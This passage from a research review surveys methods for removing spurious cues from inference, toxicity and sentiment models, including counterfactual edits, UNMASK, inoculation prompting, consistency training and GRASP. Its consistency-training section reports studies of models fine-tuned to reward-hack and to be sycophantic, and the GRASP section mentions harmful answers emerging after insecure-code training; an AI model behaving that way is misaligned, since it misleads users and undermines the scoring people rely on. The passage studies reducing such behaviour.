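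He continued training two versions of an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI. One version saw only the 14,631 edited items and their originals, while the other also saw an equal number of ordinary SNLI items, drawn afresh for each pass through the data. Consistency is the share of original-and-edited pairs for which the model gets both items right.

| Training | Ordinary SNLI accuracy | Consistency |
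|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Further training on edits and their originals | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Further training with ordinary items mixed in | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary items prevented most of the loss on SNLI without reducing the gain. A model that uses only the hypothesis has a consistency of zero, because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes.

But the edits may have introduced a new cue. GPT-5 mini turned entailments into contradictions and vice versa, and turned neutral items into one or the other, so no edited item is neutral. The label that the hypothesis suggests is also usually wrong for an edited item. A model that learned to recognise GPT-5 mini's style could therefore rule out "neutral" and avoid the label that the hypothesis suggests. It would score well on the test items because they came from the same procedure.

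Kaushik and colleagues had checked for this problem by training BERT to tell original items from edited ones. On premises, BERT did no better than always guessing "edited", and on hypotheses it did only 3 points better. Román Jaimes reports no such check and no results on HANS or any other outside test.

### Finding the cues automatically

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava introduced in August 2026, searches for cues without a person listing them:

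1. A language model reads training items without their labels and proposes cues, each with a line of Python that detects it. One line checks whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.
2. A second model checks the code. A program then merges near-duplicates and keeps cues whose association with a label holds up in two separate parts of the data. On MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to 10.
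3. GPT-4o edits each cue out of a sample of items, and the cue counts as used if the classifier's predictions shift enough.
4. The Python lines sort the training items into groups by label and by whether the cue is present. The experimenter takes equal numbers from each group and retrains only the classifier's last layer.

Retraining the last layer relies on the rest of the network already representing the real features, with the last layer only giving them too little weight. On inference, it lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. BERT's gain of 12.58 points on HANS came from using the same cues in the reweighted product of experts described earlier. The equivalent gain for RoBERTa was 4.1 points. UNMASK therefore helped on inference by finding cues that a different training objective could use to improve robustness.

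The results were reversed on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of religion, race or sexuality correlate with the toxic label. UNMASK found new cues for this dataset, and retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. An earlier study reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy using the same retraining method with hand-labelled groups. Groups based on simple word statistics raised BERT's worst-group accuracy only to 64.8%, or to 68.2% with UNMASK's statistical checks added.

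Of the ten cues on CivilComments, insults such as "idiot" changed BERT's predictions the most when removed. But an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, and editing a feature out only shows whether the classifier uses it, which doesn't settle whether it should. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that verification can filter out genuine features, because none of the 13 sentiment-word cues they tested on film reviews passed. The insults did pass, so a person still has to judge which cues are spurious.

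The method also misses cues that no short test can express. It could easily find a username in an SBIC post, but probably not the semantic clusters that Ludan and colleagues planted. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it can't detect topic or style.

### Asking for the cue during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the skewed data unchanged and adds an instruction to the training prompt to follow the cue. Wichers and colleagues tested it on the restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. Each training prompt included a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews," which the test prompt omitted.

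The idea is that the instruction already tells the model to score these reviews higher, so training doesn't have to make this its default. With the best wording, Llama 3 8B recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on the reversed test set. Changing only the test prompt, to say that reviews in any category could score from 0 to 4, made little difference.

Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse. Instructions tended to work better the more strongly they made the model follow the cue before fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.90 across the prompts). Experimenters can therefore compare wordings before training.

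Inoculation requires the experimenter to know what the cue is, although the model doesn't need an obvious marker for it. The method also beat the alternatives when the planted cue was a mention of food and the prompt didn't list the review's concepts. As a side effect, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than an ordinary fine-tuned model when the test prompt included an instruction to do so.

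This is the only change to the training data or prompt that has clearly worked against a planted cue in a language model of this size. It hasn't been tested comparably on inference, where the instruction would have to be something like "pairs with a plural noun are entailments". The correlation of 0.90 suggests that it would work only if the model could follow such an odd instruction before training.

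### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer to different versions of a prompt, or trains it on answers selected from its own output. It needs few or no labels, so it is easy to add after fine-tuning. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to 108 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to behave badly in various ways. Some of the models had learned the ambiance cue.

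The methods had almost no systematic effect on how much models relied on the cue. They generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to suppress behaviour that varies across prompts or samples and to reinforce stable behaviour.

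Their analysis of methods that pick one of several answers helps to explain the null result. For example, keeping the answer in which the model is most confident reduces reliance on a cue only if answers that follow the cue tend to have lower confidence, and there is no reason to expect training on a strong cue to lower that confidence. Two of the seven methods instead train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without one. One of these, Chua and colleagues' method, requires the experimenter to know the cue.

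### Blocking the largest change to the weights

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that needs no description of the cue. It first fine-tunes the model on the skewed data in the ordinary way, using LoRA. For each weight matrix it then finds the single direction in which the matrix changed most, written as *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are vectors of length 1. Finally, it discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again, replacing each gradient *g* with

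*g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ.

This subtracts the part of the gradient along *uv*ᵀ, so the second round of training can't change the weights in that direction. Anything the pretrained model already represented there stays. That could be an advantage over methods such as LEACE, which erase the cue from the model's representations.

GRASP assumes that the spurious feature pushes the weights in the same direction on every item, and more strongly than the task does, while the task's varied parts push in different directions. The team's examples fit this assumption. In one, ordinary fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code also led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. GRASP eliminated those answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. It also reduced a similar effect of training on bad medical advice by a factor of about five, and more than halved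 a political shift caused by training on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users.

A cue in a two-label inference set may not meet the assumption, because the real relation between the sentences also pushes the model towards the same two labels on every item. If that push is stronger than the cue's, GRASP would block the task and leave the cue. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise inspecting the direction before removing it, which would be hard for a cue that nobody has identified.

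### Which tasks and cues have the tests covered?

| Remedy | Tasks | Type of cue |
|---|---|---|
| Human edits (Kaushik and colleagues; Joshi and He) | Inference, sentiment, yes-or-no questions about a passage | Natural |
| Generated and filtered data (Wu and colleagues) | Inference | Natural |
| Noun replacement and generated sentences (Yang, Hwang and So) | Inference | Natural |
| Edits by GPT-5 mini (Román Jaimes) | Inference | Natural |
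| UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Inference, toxicity, sentiment | Natural |
| Inoculation prompting (Wichers and colleagues) | Sentiment, coding, mathematics, replies to online posts | Planted, in the sentiment data |
| Consistency training (Africa and Mani) | Sentiment and three kinds of bad behaviour | Planted, in the sentiment data |
| GRASP (Gilligan-Lee and colleagues) | Coding, medical advice, financial advice | A trait shared by the whole training set |

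None of these studies used a commonsense benchmark, so none tested a remedy on planted cues in commonsense data. The closest equivalent is Balanced COPA, which uses twin items, but its cues occur naturally.

Commonsense data can be harder to edit than SNLI, because turning a true claim in CREAK into a false one takes knowledge of the subject. ComVE is an exception, because swapping the two statements in an item reverses the label without changing the input's length. Adding a swapped copy of every item would therefore reduce the strength of a planted length cue from 1 to 0, and nobody would need to write new text or know that length was the cue.
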